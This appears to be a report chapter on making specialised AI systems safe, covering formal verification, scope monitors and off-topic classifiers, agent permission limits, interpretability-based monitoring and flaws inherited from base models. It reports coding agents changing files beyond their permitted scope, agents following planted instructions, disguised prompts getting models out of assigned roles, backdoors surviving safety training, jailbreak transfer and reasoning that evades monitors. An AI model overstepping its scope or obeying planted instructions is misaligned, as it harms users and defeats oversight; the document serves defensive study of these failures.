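Checking a proof is mechanical, even when finding it takes an enormous search. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, point to a proof checker for the mathematical language Metamath that has only 300 lines of code. People can examine a program that short very thoroughly, and they don't have to trust the model that produced the proof. The checker will reject a faulty proof whether it comes from a general chatbot, a coding specialist or a jailbroken model. Popular tools for verifying programs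 are larger, so their users have to trust more software.

A proof also prevents the simplest way of gaming tests. A program with hard-coded answers for two years can pass tests on those years, but nobody can prove that it recognises every leap year.

Models have become good at this work. DafnyBench is a set of 782 programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Each comes with its specification, and the model has to add the hints the verifier needs to complete the proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that Claude 3 Opus had the best score at the benchmark's release, 68%. *AxDafny* (2026) reports 92.7% for a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

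Writing both the program and the proof is harder. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites results from a larger benchmark in which models start from a formal specification and can revise their work after seeing the verifier's errors. The share of problems solved by at least one model was 82.2% in Dafny, 44.3% in Verus (a verifier for the Rust language) and 26.8% in Lean. GPT-5 was the best single model in Verus and Lean, so current models would probably do considerably better.

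### Proving the wrong thing

A proof guarantees only the statement it proves. Suppose a user wants a program that returns the largest number in a list. The table shows three conditions somebody might write, and the answers each would allow for the list 5, 3, 7.

| Condition on the result | Allowed answers |
|---|---|
| It is not negative | 0, 7, 1,000 and many others |
| It is at least as large as every number in the list | 7 and anything larger |
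| It is also one of the numbers in the list | Only 7 |

A program that always returns 0 provably meets the condition in the top row. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, use this example to illustrate the problem of weak conditions, which they also measured. They rebuilt an earlier system for generating verified code, using Claude Opus 4.7 as the model, and ran it on a standard set of programming problems. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no condition on the result. For those programs, the verifier had established little more than that they were well formed and would finish.

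Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a condition that referred to a separately defined specification. Another 3.4% had conditions written directly into the program, which may be perfectly good. The earlier system's instructions did not ask for such conditions, so the main fault is calling its programs "verified" without saying what the verifier had proved.

Vempaty and colleagues' system requires every program to refer to a separate specification, but 11% of the accepted programs in one set of problems and 15% in another still failed hidden tests. Faulty tests or a mistake in translating the programs into Rust could explain some of these failures, but the most likely general cause is an incomplete specification.

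The statements proved in *AxDafny* did not cover speed or memory. On 100 harder problems, the system produced 52 verified programs, but after translation into Python only six passed the original tests. Of the rest, 44 ran too slowly and two used too much memory. None failed by giving a wrong answer, so the proofs had apparently ensured correct output.

One remedy is to test the specification by turning its condition into a small program and running it on answers known to be right or wrong. A condition that accepts 0 as the largest of 5, 3 and 7 would fail at once. This has the same limits as ordinary testing, though a specification is usually shorter than the program and easier for an expert to read. A narrow field helps because its experts can review a specification once and reuse it many times, whichever model writes the programs.

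### The case for provable safety

Some researchers want to use proofs to control AI systems much more capable than today's. Tegmark and Omohundro propose that powerful AI should run only as proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. The hardware would not run anything else. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a broader approach, in which a world model predicts the effects of an AI system's actions and a specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that the system doesn't.

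Tegmark and Omohundro reason that a computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it. They add that a sufficiently capable AI may find that violation. They are right that a violation must exist if the computer is fully described. It is less certain that an attacker would find it, because that can be as hard as finding a proof. But the attacks on Go programs suggest that it would be unwise to rely on this difficulty.

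The case also depends on AI being able to produce proofs easily. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro conceded that AI couldn't yet do everything they needed, and progress on DafnyBench since then supports their expectation that it soon would. AI would write the code and the proof, but not the checker, and humans would keep control of the specification.

Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal is weaker on how to obtain the code. They expect that most powerful systems would have to stop being neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. Another AI would extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary software. Nobody has done this for a capable language model, and they worry that a model able to rewrite all its own knowledge as code might need to be as capable as the systems they want to control. Dalrymple and colleagues avoid this problem because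 their approach can check a system's outputs without converting the network to code.

Someone also has to write the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues say this is routine for automatic controllers and often possible for other domain-specific AI, but very hard for a requirement such as a chatbot never giving harmful advice. An easily measured substitute for harm may stop matching real harm once a capable system optimises for it. They argue that other approaches to AI safety mostly need formal objectives too, and that AI can help by finding cases where two proposed specifications conflict. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with simpler goals, such as software that nobody can log into without valid credentials.

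### Modelling the world

The most common objection is that a proof applies to symbols, and the world may behave differently. The essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified that bugs in the landing software would not make it fail, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a transistor wouldn't break.

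Biology is much harder to model than a landing. The essay notes that in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need data about the particular patient. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* says some of these proposals would require "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

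Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model need not be complete and can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a property proved over $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

A guarantee over 1,000 steps holds with a probability of at least 99.9% if $\epsilon$ is one in a million, but this lower bound falls to 37% if $\epsilon$ is one in a thousand. The formula is useful, but someone has to find $\epsilon$, which in a complicated environment means collecting evidence that has all the limits of statistical testing.

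A world model can also allow for every behaviour in a set without predicting which one will occur. The designers of a self-driving car could assume that any pedestrian might step into the road at any moment. The proof would then hold whatever the pedestrian did, though the car might have to drive very slowly.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so world models good enough for safety proofs must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every plan. Their strongest reply is that all safety methods depend on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

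*On Controllability of AI* (2020) includes a related objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. This seems a minor problem compared with modelling a patient, since present theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions and a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions.

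The British research agency ARIA, which funds work on these ideas, has moved towards computing, where the world is easier to model. It now expects its *Safeguarded AI* programme, formerly led by Dalrymple, to begin with cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA (2025) explains that feedback is much faster in information technology, and that an American defence programme had already shown that formally verified software can be meaningfully secure.

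### Which parts need a narrow domain

A restricted domain helps with only some of the parts of a provably safe system.

| Part | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Proof about a network | A small network whose inputs have a clear meaning |
| Model that writes programs and proofs | Skill at the task, but no narrowness |
| Proof checker | Simplicity, so that people can trust it |
| Specification | A task with an exact definition of success |
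| World model | Surroundings that people can predict or bound |

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a narrow prover, trained only on mathematics and computer science and allowed to interact only with a proof checker, so that it learns little about the outside world. That might make the prover less dangerous, but the checker would catch false proofs from a general prover too.

A narrow subject does not guarantee an exact specification or a simple world model, as two examples from Dalrymple and colleagues show. An AI system that translates programs from one language to another mainly has to preserve what each program does, whether it calculates wages or runs a game. This can be difficult to specify exactly, but doing so requires no theory of wages. A medical diagnosis system covers only one field, but its world model would have to describe the human body.

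A hospital could use a general model and still prove that prescriptions stay within dose limits. The model would talk to the doctor and fill in a prescription form, and a small verified program would block any dose above the limit for that patient. The proof would cover every form the model could produce, even after an update or a successful jailbreak, as long as no prescription could bypass the program and the patient's record was correct. It would not show that the patient needed the drug or that the model's statements to the doctor were true.

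## Detecting failures and out-of-scope use in operation

A program that blocks overdoses protects patients from one error its makers foresaw. Other errors will get past the tests and proofs, so operators have to notice them while the system is running. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. It warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are unclear.

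A narrow purpose should make monitoring easier because ordinary traffic is more uniform. Most messages to a billing chatbot concern charges, refunds and due dates, so a request for a Python program stands out, whereas it would be routine for a general chatbot. The billing company can also decline anything off-topic without first working out whether it is dangerous. It doesn't need a policy on explosives, for example, because it can refuse those questions as off-topic.

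Some evidence suggests that checking whether requests are on topic can also catch harmful ones. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, trained small classifiers to recognise off-topic requests. They then took harmful requests from three test collections and paired each with instructions for a random specialised assistant. The better classifier flagged between 86% and 99% of these requests as off-topic.

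### Checks between the message and the reply

A hospital might use an AI assistant to answer nurses' questions about drugs. The simplest check on out-of-scope use is a paragraph of standing instructions that limits the model to those questions. The model itself has to apply this limit, so a message that confuses the model can also defeat the check.

A separate classifier can check whether each message is off-topic before the model reads it. A new product has no records of real use to train the classifier on, so Chua and colleagues had GPT-4o generate more than two million pairs of instructions and user messages, half on-topic and half off-topic. They fine-tuned small models on some of these pairs to estimate the probability that a message is off-topic. The operator chooses a threshold, and any message whose estimated probability is above it gets a standard refusal or goes to a person.

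Such a classifier needs examples of what to reject, whereas a detector of unusual inputs needs only examples of normal traffic. In a simple version, a program turns each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then flags new messages that are far from all past ones. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) looks for similar departures from normal in the model's internal signals.

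Another program can check the model's replies against the rules of the domain, as the overdose-blocking program does, and hold back any that fail.

The operator can also limit what the system can do, whatever the model writes. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) gives the example of an airline's customer-service agent that can use only reservation tools, such as ticket lookup and refunds. It can't run programs or open web pages. A user might still talk this agent into writing malware, but the agent couldn't run it.

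### Whether instructions keep a model on topic

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well instructions work by giving each of 26 general models the instructions for 21 single-purpose assistants, including a bank helper, a human-resources helper and a medical scheduler. The instructions listed allowed and forbidden behaviour with examples of both, supplied a standard refusal and included rules for resisting manipulation.

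Each assistant then received 50 on-topic questions, written by GPT-5 and checked by three people, and 3,351 factual exam questions unrelated to its purpose. It also received the same exam questions after another model had disguised them as on-topic. For example, a question about the boiling point of ethanol might become a question to the human-resources helper about what to put in a staff safety quiz. The table shows the English results for seven of the models.

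| Model | On-topic questions answered | Plain off-topic questions declined | Disguised off-topic questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

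Instructions were enough to make good models decline off-topic questions that weren't disguised. Disguised questions got past most of the models, though the two best declined at least 95% of them. Today's leading models may do better, but a company with a simple task often picks a small, cheap model, and many of these did badly. Llama-3.1 (8B), for example, declined only 25% of plain off-topic questions and 2% of disguised ones. High scores don't guarantee refusals either, since Lei and colleagues found a further rewording that got ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer a programming question outside their assigned role.

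An assistant that answers an off-topic chemistry question does little damage, but Lei and colleagues count it as a serious failure because they think a model that fails to recognise obviously off-topic questions can't be trusted with subtler rules. That seems reasonable for rules that exist only in the instructions, such as a ban on discussing refunds. The failure is weaker evidence of how a model will handle dangerous requests, because developers separately train models to refuse those.

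Answering one off-topic question can also make a model more likely to answer others. After Llama-3.3 had answered one disguised question as the human-resources helper, it declined only 53% of plain off-topic questions, down from 99.6%. Gemma-3 (27B) still declined nearly all the plain ones, but its refusal rate for disguised questions fell from 74% to 23%. An operator who detects an off-topic answer should probably end the conversation and start a new one.

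Two simple fixes each add a sentence or so after the user's message. The first tells the model to forget the text above, focus on its original instructions and then respond. This reminder raised Llama-3.3's refusals of disguised questions from 4% to 85% and barely reduced its answers to on-topic ones. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusals from 37% to 94%, but the share of on-topic questions the model answered fell from 97% to 57%. In Hindi, it cut the share of on-topic questions Mistral answered from 67% to 19%. The second fix asks the model to rewrite the question in its shortest form before responding, which tends to remove the disguise. With this fix, Flash-Lite refused fewer disguised questions (71%) than with the reminder but answered more on-topic ones (82%). Neither fix is safe to add without testing it on the model being used and in every language that customers use.

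Small differences in wording may explain why studies disagree. In one of the roles tested in *PVDetector* (2026), Llama-3.1 (8B) declined 99% of questions from the same exam collection. The model was instructed to begin with "Yes" if responding and "No" if refusing, so the decision about scope came before the rest of the output. The roles and other instructions also differed, but requiring the decision first looks easy to try.

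### Training a model to decline

If instructions are not enough, developers can change the model or add something that reads its internal signals. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, compared several such methods on small open models. Plain fine-tuning teaches the model to answer allowed requests and to reply "I cannot answer that" to unwanted ones. Preference training shows the model a good and a bad reply to each request and teaches it to favour the good one. A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal signals to decide whether to accept a request, and it leaves the model itself unchanged.

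The remaining method, circuit breakers, alters those signals directly. Let $r_{\text{old}}$ be the signals that a request produces in the original model and $r_{\text{new}}$ the signals in the model under training. Training tries to make two quantities small:

$$L_{\text{allowed}} = \lVert r_{\text{old}} - r_{\text{new}} \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{unwanted}} = \max\bigl(0,\ \cos(r_{\text{old}}, r_{\text{new}})\bigr)$$

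The signals for allowed requests should not change. For unwanted requests, the second quantity reaches zero when the new signals are at right angles to the old ones, and the model can then no longer process the request normally.

One experiment allowed requests for six language tasks, such as summarising articles and judging the sentiment of reviews. The researchers trained Mistral-7B to decline requests for mathematics and programming, then also tested it on types of request absent from its training, such as biology questions and recipes.

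| Method | Allowed requests declined | Mathematics and programming declined | New kinds of unwanted request declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sentence instruction | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Plain fine-tuning taught the model to decline the kinds of request it had seen in training, but it declined fewer requests of new kinds than a model given only the instruction. This is a serious weakness, because nobody can list everything that a billing chatbot should not discuss. In other experiments, plain fine-tuning did much better when the training examples covered many kinds of unwanted request, and Yunis and colleagues recommend it, along with probes, for most developers. Circuit breakers did better when there were few examples and resisted adversarial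 prompts best, but they were difficult to tune.

All these methods limit what the model will answer, but none is designed to erase what it knows. Plain fine-tuning and preference training changed the model's internal signals mainly at the end of the prompt, while circuit breakers changed them throughout. Yunis and colleagues suggest this is why circuit breakers were harder to get around.

### The cost of false alarms

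The probe rejected the most new kinds of unwanted request, but it also rejected almost a fifth of the allowed ones. In real use, where nearly all queries are legitimate, even a far lower error rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a system receives a million queries a day and 0.1% of them are out of scope. A detector that catches 95% of these raises 950 correct alarms. If it also flags 1% of the 999,000 legitimate queries, it raises 9,990 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct.

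In general, if a fraction $r$ of queries is out of scope, the detector catches a fraction $c$ of those, and it wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the rest, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{rc}{rc + (1-r)f}$$

| False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share that are real | Daily review, at one minute per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% | 182 hours |
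| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% | 32 hours |
| 0.01% | 950 | 100 | 90% | 17 hours |

Catching every out-of-scope query rather than 95% would hardly change the top row, where the share would still be about 9%. The false-alarm rate matters far more, so a narrow purpose helps monitoring mainly to the extent that it lowers this rate. A hospital could set a tight threshold if its nurses all ask about doses in similar terms, but if it invites patients to describe their problems in their own words, it would need a looser one or false alarms would annoy many of them.

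Published scores can make this problem hard to see. Chua and colleagues' best classifier caught 99% of the off-topic messages in their test, and 99% of the messages it flagged were off-topic. But half of the test messages were off-topic, so these scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 1% of the on-topic ones. With the traffic above, it would raise 990 correct alarms and about 9,990 false ones.

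A general model may catch more out-of-scope requests than a narrow classifier but also raise more false alarms. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) compared Anthropic's Claude with RoBERTa, a much smaller language model fine-tuned to sort users' requests into fixed categories. Claude caught 85.6% of the out-of-scope requests and RoBERTa caught 58.1%. The paper concludes that Claude's broad knowledge helps most with detecting such requests. However, the paper's combined scores imply that about 98% of RoBERTa's alarms were correct, against about 84% of Claude's. Claude therefore raised roughly ten times as many false alarms for every correct one, which would matter a great deal if out-of-scope requests were rare.

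Operators can use both kinds of detector in sequence. If a second detector, also with a 95% catch rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, examined only the 10,940 messages flagged in the first example, it would flag about 902 real cases and 100 false ones. This assumes the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. In practice, both will often wrongly flag the same oddly worded but legitimate questions, so the improvement would be smaller.

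When a monitor correctly flags a message, the operator still has to decide how the system should respond. A standard refusal would be a terrible reply to a customer who mentions to a billing assistant that they no longer want to live, so the operator needs a separate rule for such messages.

### Keeping agents within their task

For an agent that changes files or records, the scope includes what it may change as well as what it may discuss. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested three coding agents on 128 requests each. With the original requests, Claude Code made changes outside the permitted scope in 13 tasks, Codex in 54 and Qwen Code in 24. When each request included a statement of the scope, no agent made changes outside it. The share of tasks that finished in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from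 34% to 99% for Codex, but only from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. The permission checks wrongly blocked about 6%, 1% and 0% of actions, respectively.

These results are unusually good, and they suggest that many agents overstep because nobody has told them where to stop. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests a harder case, in which the agent can't finish its task without breaking a rule. In one task, the agent has to find a hidden code in a helpdesk system without changing who owns any ticket, but it can reach the code only by changing a ticket's owner. Any agent that reports the code has therefore overstepped, so no judge has to interpret its behaviour.

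Operators also shouldn't assume that an agent will refuse to do what it would refuse to write. *Mind the GAP* (2026), which tested agents in roles such as legal research and drug-safety monitoring, reports that safety in text does not carry over to the use of tools. Limits enforced by ordinary software are more dependable than an agent's refusals. For example, a law firm's assistant that has no permission to delete files can't delete evidence, even if a client persuades it to try.

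A narrow purpose is a clear advantage here because the airline's agent can do its whole job with a few tools, while a general agent needs to run programs and browse the web to be useful. The advantage comes from the short list of tools, so it is the same whether the model behind the agent is specialised or general.

### Failures that stay on topic

A scope check will miss a wrong dose or an invented court judgment in a legal brief, because both are on topic. A detector of unusual inputs will miss them too, because the nurse or lawyer asked an ordinary question.

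Such failures are common among agents. *SABER* (2026) tested coding agents in working project environments, and even the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, caused harm in 54.7% of runs. The scenarios contained traps, including harmful requests and instructions planted by attackers, so the figure is a poor guide to how often agents cause harm in ordinary work. The agent had misunderstood its task in 47.7% of the harmful runs, followed planted instructions in 25.4%, and complied with a harmful request in 25.1%. A scope check might have caught some of the planted instructions, but a misunderstanding of a legitimate task is harder to catch because the agent still appears to be doing its assigned work.

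Checks on outputs can catch some of these errors, and such checks are easier to write for a narrow domain. A program can confirm that a cited court judgment exists, but it can't as easily confirm that the judgment supports the argument. Similarly, a program can block a drug dose above the maximum but may pass one too low to work.

Monitors can use domain knowledge too. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) describes a mental-health chatbot that told an anxious user, "As a mental health professional, I've worked with many individuals" with similar feelings. A general language model that graded the reply underestimated how serious this false claim was. A detector that also used features chosen with knowledge of the field identified it with complete confidence. The paper reports the same pattern in its other examples, although the specialised detector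 also made mistakes. A company could add a monitor like this to a general chatbot, but would need a different one for every field users ask about.

### Looking inside the model

A model's internal signals might reveal a problem even when its output looks normal. Lindsey considers this urgent because monitors commonly read the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, but newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

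One recent approach translates the signals into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy learns to describe a set of internal signals $h$ in words, and the second learns to rebuild the signals from that description alone. Training reduces the average error

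$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt version. A description that leaves out something important makes the signals harder to rebuild, so the first copy learns to include it.

The method has already helped with real faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, which led the researchers to training examples with translated questions but untranslated answers. However, the descriptions can get details wrong. For a text about a historical dynasty, one might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across several descriptions and confirm them by other means.

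That is practical for an investigator examining a few suspicious conversations but not for a hospital with thousands of replies an hour. Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools in production, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Specialised models are not generally easier to read in this way. A model that is narrow by fine-tuning has as many neurons as its base model, and Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions that the neurons acquired in pretraining. A model that is narrow in capability can be much smaller, which makes it easier to read, but the flaw in Epic's first sepsis model went unnoticed for years even though people could read every weight.

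A narrow purpose makes it easier to decide what to look for. The probe in Yunis and colleagues' experiment only had to distinguish allowed requests from others, and it did so fairly well without anyone understanding how the model worked. Labelled examples are also easier to collect in one domain. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons selected by function detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A company with a single-purpose product and good records may therefore do better with an ordinary classifier.

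Internal signals will probably help least in detecting false information that a model learned in training. A model that invents a court judgment may carry some internal trace of having made it up, but there is no reason to expect a model that learned a wrong dose from an outdated guideline to process that dose differently from a correct one. A pharmacist or an up-to-date formulary is a better check for that kind of error.

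The base model gives makers of fine-tuned specialist models an extra source of evidence. Shone and Dunlap took fine-tuned models that researchers had deliberately given hidden behaviours and compared them neuron by neuron with their base models, which helped an auditor find those behaviours. This comparison can reveal what the extra training changed, but not a flaw that was already in the base model.

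## What a specialist inherits from its base model

A specialist made by fine-tuning usually keeps much of its base model's behaviour. Fine-tuning, like pretraining, adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the error $L(\theta; D)$ on a dataset $D$, but in fine-tuning $D$ contains only domain examples, such as requests paired with the desired answers. If a request never occurs in $D$, the model's answer to it does not affect the error. Training may still change that answer, but only as a side effect, because the same weights handle many kinds of request.

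### Two models that pass the same tests

Suppose a very simple model scores how urgently a patient needs care:

$$\text{score} = w_1 c + w_2 m$$

In this invented example, $c$ is 1 if the patient has chest pain and $m$ is 1 if the patient is a man; otherwise each is 0. The correct score for anyone with chest pain is 4, but all the training examples are men. Two companies fine-tune different base models on these examples. The error depends only on $w_1 + w_2$, so each training step changes both weights by the same amount until they add up to 4.

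| | From base A | From base B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before training | 0 and 0 | −2 and 2 |
| Weights after training | 2 and 2 | 0 and 4 |
| Man's score, before and after | 0, then 4 | 0, then 4 |
| Woman's score, before and after | 0, then 2 | −2, then 0 |

Both models now score every man correctly, so testing them on more men would never reveal a difference. Both still score women too low, and the model from base B is further off. Training raised the women's scores by 2 in each model, although no example required it, so the gap between the models did not change.

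A specialised model's behaviour can be unconstrained wherever training examples are missing, even within its subject. A medical model, for example, might have been trained on no cases of women with chest pain. Real networks have billions of weights, so there are many ways for them to match on the training examples and differ elsewhere.

Even on the kind of text it was trained on, a model can make fewer prediction errors without gaining knowledge. *MedLLM* (2026) describes a medical model with fewer than a billion weights. During training on 1.26 billion tokens of medical text, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell by about half, but its average exam score stayed at about 30%. The model had learned to imitate medical writing without learning many more medical facts, though a larger model might do better.

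### False medical facts

Pretraining text contains a lot of bad medical advice. *Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) searched open collections of training text for 12 disputed claims. In one collection, among documents that took a side, 31% supported the claim that vaccines cause autism and 66% supported magnet therapy for arthritis. The supporting documents came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles.

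They then asked general and medically trained models about the claims, either directly ("Is there any evidence that X causes Y?") or with a leading question ("How does X cause Y?").

| Question | General models that supported the claim | Medical models that supported the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10% | 17% |
| Leading | 31% | 27% |

With only 12 claims, these differences are too small to show which group is better, but the medical training had not removed the problem. One likely reason is that research papers and clinical guidelines seldom discuss whether vaccines contain microchips, so training on them does little to change a model's answer.

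Somebody could also plant false facts in the pretraining data. *Silent Sabotage During Fine-Tuning* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a large pretraining dataset with medical misinformation. The resulting model made more medical mistakes but scored just as well on common medical benchmarks.

Errors in the fine-tuning data may do less damage. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 2,000 medical questions with correct answers and 125 questions about fever with wrong ones. Its accuracy on other fever questions was 79.8% before fine-tuning and between 79.8% and 82.0% afterwards, depending on how they had made the answers wrong. This is reassuring for a hospital whose records contain mistakes, but 125 corrections may likewise fail to remove a false claim the model learned in pretraining.

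A medical exam can reveal a false fact that a model has learned only if it includes a question about that fact, and sometimes not even then. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They then tested the models in a game where a fixed program chose a country's capital from eight cities, using only the model's yes-or-no answers about groups of cities. After training on a moderate number of false statements, one small model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly. Yet the false training changed the program's choice from the true capital to the one planted in training in 18 games, and 12 of those games came from these 15 cases. Two truthfully trained models differed in this way in only 1.5 such games on average.

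Further training on the true facts corrected the model's direct answers but not the decisions that depended on those facts. Broad exams were even less informative. In a larger model, accuracy on 14,042 exam questions was only 0.31 percentage points lower after training on false statements about capitals than after training on true ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Bias between patients

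A model can also inherit stereotypes about patients. *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 958 social histories from French hospital notes, which covered topics such as occupation and smoking. Words that revealed gender were removed. The models predicted each patient's gender on a scale from 1 (female) to 7 (male), where 4 meant uncertain. The three medical models' predictions were skewed in the same direction as those of the general models from their families, and slightly more strongly.

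Two of those medical models started from an earlier version of Llama than the one in the comparison, so medical training may not explain the whole increase. The task is also artificial, since a hospital would rarely ask a model to guess a patient's gender. But assumptions about gender can affect care. In the paper's example, a model suggested menstrual problems for a patient recorded as male.

General models restricted to a narrow use have the same problem. *Bias after Prompting* (2025), from researchers at Apple, compared general models before and after they were adapted to a task with prompts. On a test of which person a pronoun refers to, the correlation between gender bias before and after was at least 0.94. None of the prompts meant to reduce bias worked consistently. Specialised models do not always inherit bias, though. According to *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained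 and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024), earlier studies found that bias in a pretrained model did not predict bias after fine-tuning for a specific task.

Researchers disagree about how much bias reaches clinical decisions. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an experiment by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different patient identities. The models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients with the same symptoms.

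Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, found nothing comparable when they varied race and sex in pain cases. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations, and none of 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Pain ratings were practically equal, but the evidence on opioids was weaker because, in the first of their two studies, they could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points.

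The models differed much more from one another. Depending on the model and its settings, the same white male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses. Some of this spread may come from differences in software and prompt format, but it suggests that the choice of base model could affect a patient's treatment more than their race does.

An ordinary medical exam would miss this kind of bias because each patient appears only once. Testers need pairs of cases that differ only in the patient's identity. They also need to read the model's explanations, since *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a model may add assumptions about a patient's lifestyle or pain without changing its final answer.

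### Jailbreaks and hidden triggers

Fine-tuned models also share weaknesses with their base. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that jailbreaks developed on a public base model worked significantly better on its fine-tuned versions than jailbreaks developed on unrelated models. Keeping a specialist model's weights secret may therefore not protect it from jailbreaks if its base model is public. Medical or legal exams won't reveal this weakness, because they don't include attempts to get around a model's refusals.

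A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is harder to find because the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular signal, then does something its users don't want. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, written for health systems, cites research by Anthropic in which such behaviour survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training against adversarial inputs. Ordinary fine-tuning might not remove the backdoor, because the hidden behaviour isn't penalised if no training example contains the trigger.

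Tests drawn from ordinary use would also miss a backdoor, because they wouldn't contain the signal that triggers it. Passing even 30,000 such tests wouldn't show how the model responds to that signal. Researchers planted the backdoors in these experiments, so the results don't show that backdoors are common in commercial specialist models.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Developers can train a specialist on another model's outputs. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that this can pass on the other model's traits even when the outputs contain no reference to them, an effect they called subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student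 names cats more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the two models starting from the same weights. In simplified form, suppose the student has weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher has $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a small change that includes the preference for cats. On any input, their outputs differ by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ records how much each output responds to each weight. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, a small step of size $\eta$ changes the student's weights by about $\eta J^\top J \Delta$. How far this goes in the teacher's direction depends on

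$$\Delta^\top(\eta J^\top J\Delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. Training on numbers can therefore give the student part of the change that made the teacher prefer cats. The argument does not apply to a student that starts from very different weights, because $\Delta$ is then not small.

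The effect can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves. With the right settings, the share of the student's answers naming a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. But when the researchers removed the standing instructions that had accompanied the training examples, the share was only 12.9%. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, a common and cheaper method that trains only a small set of added weights.

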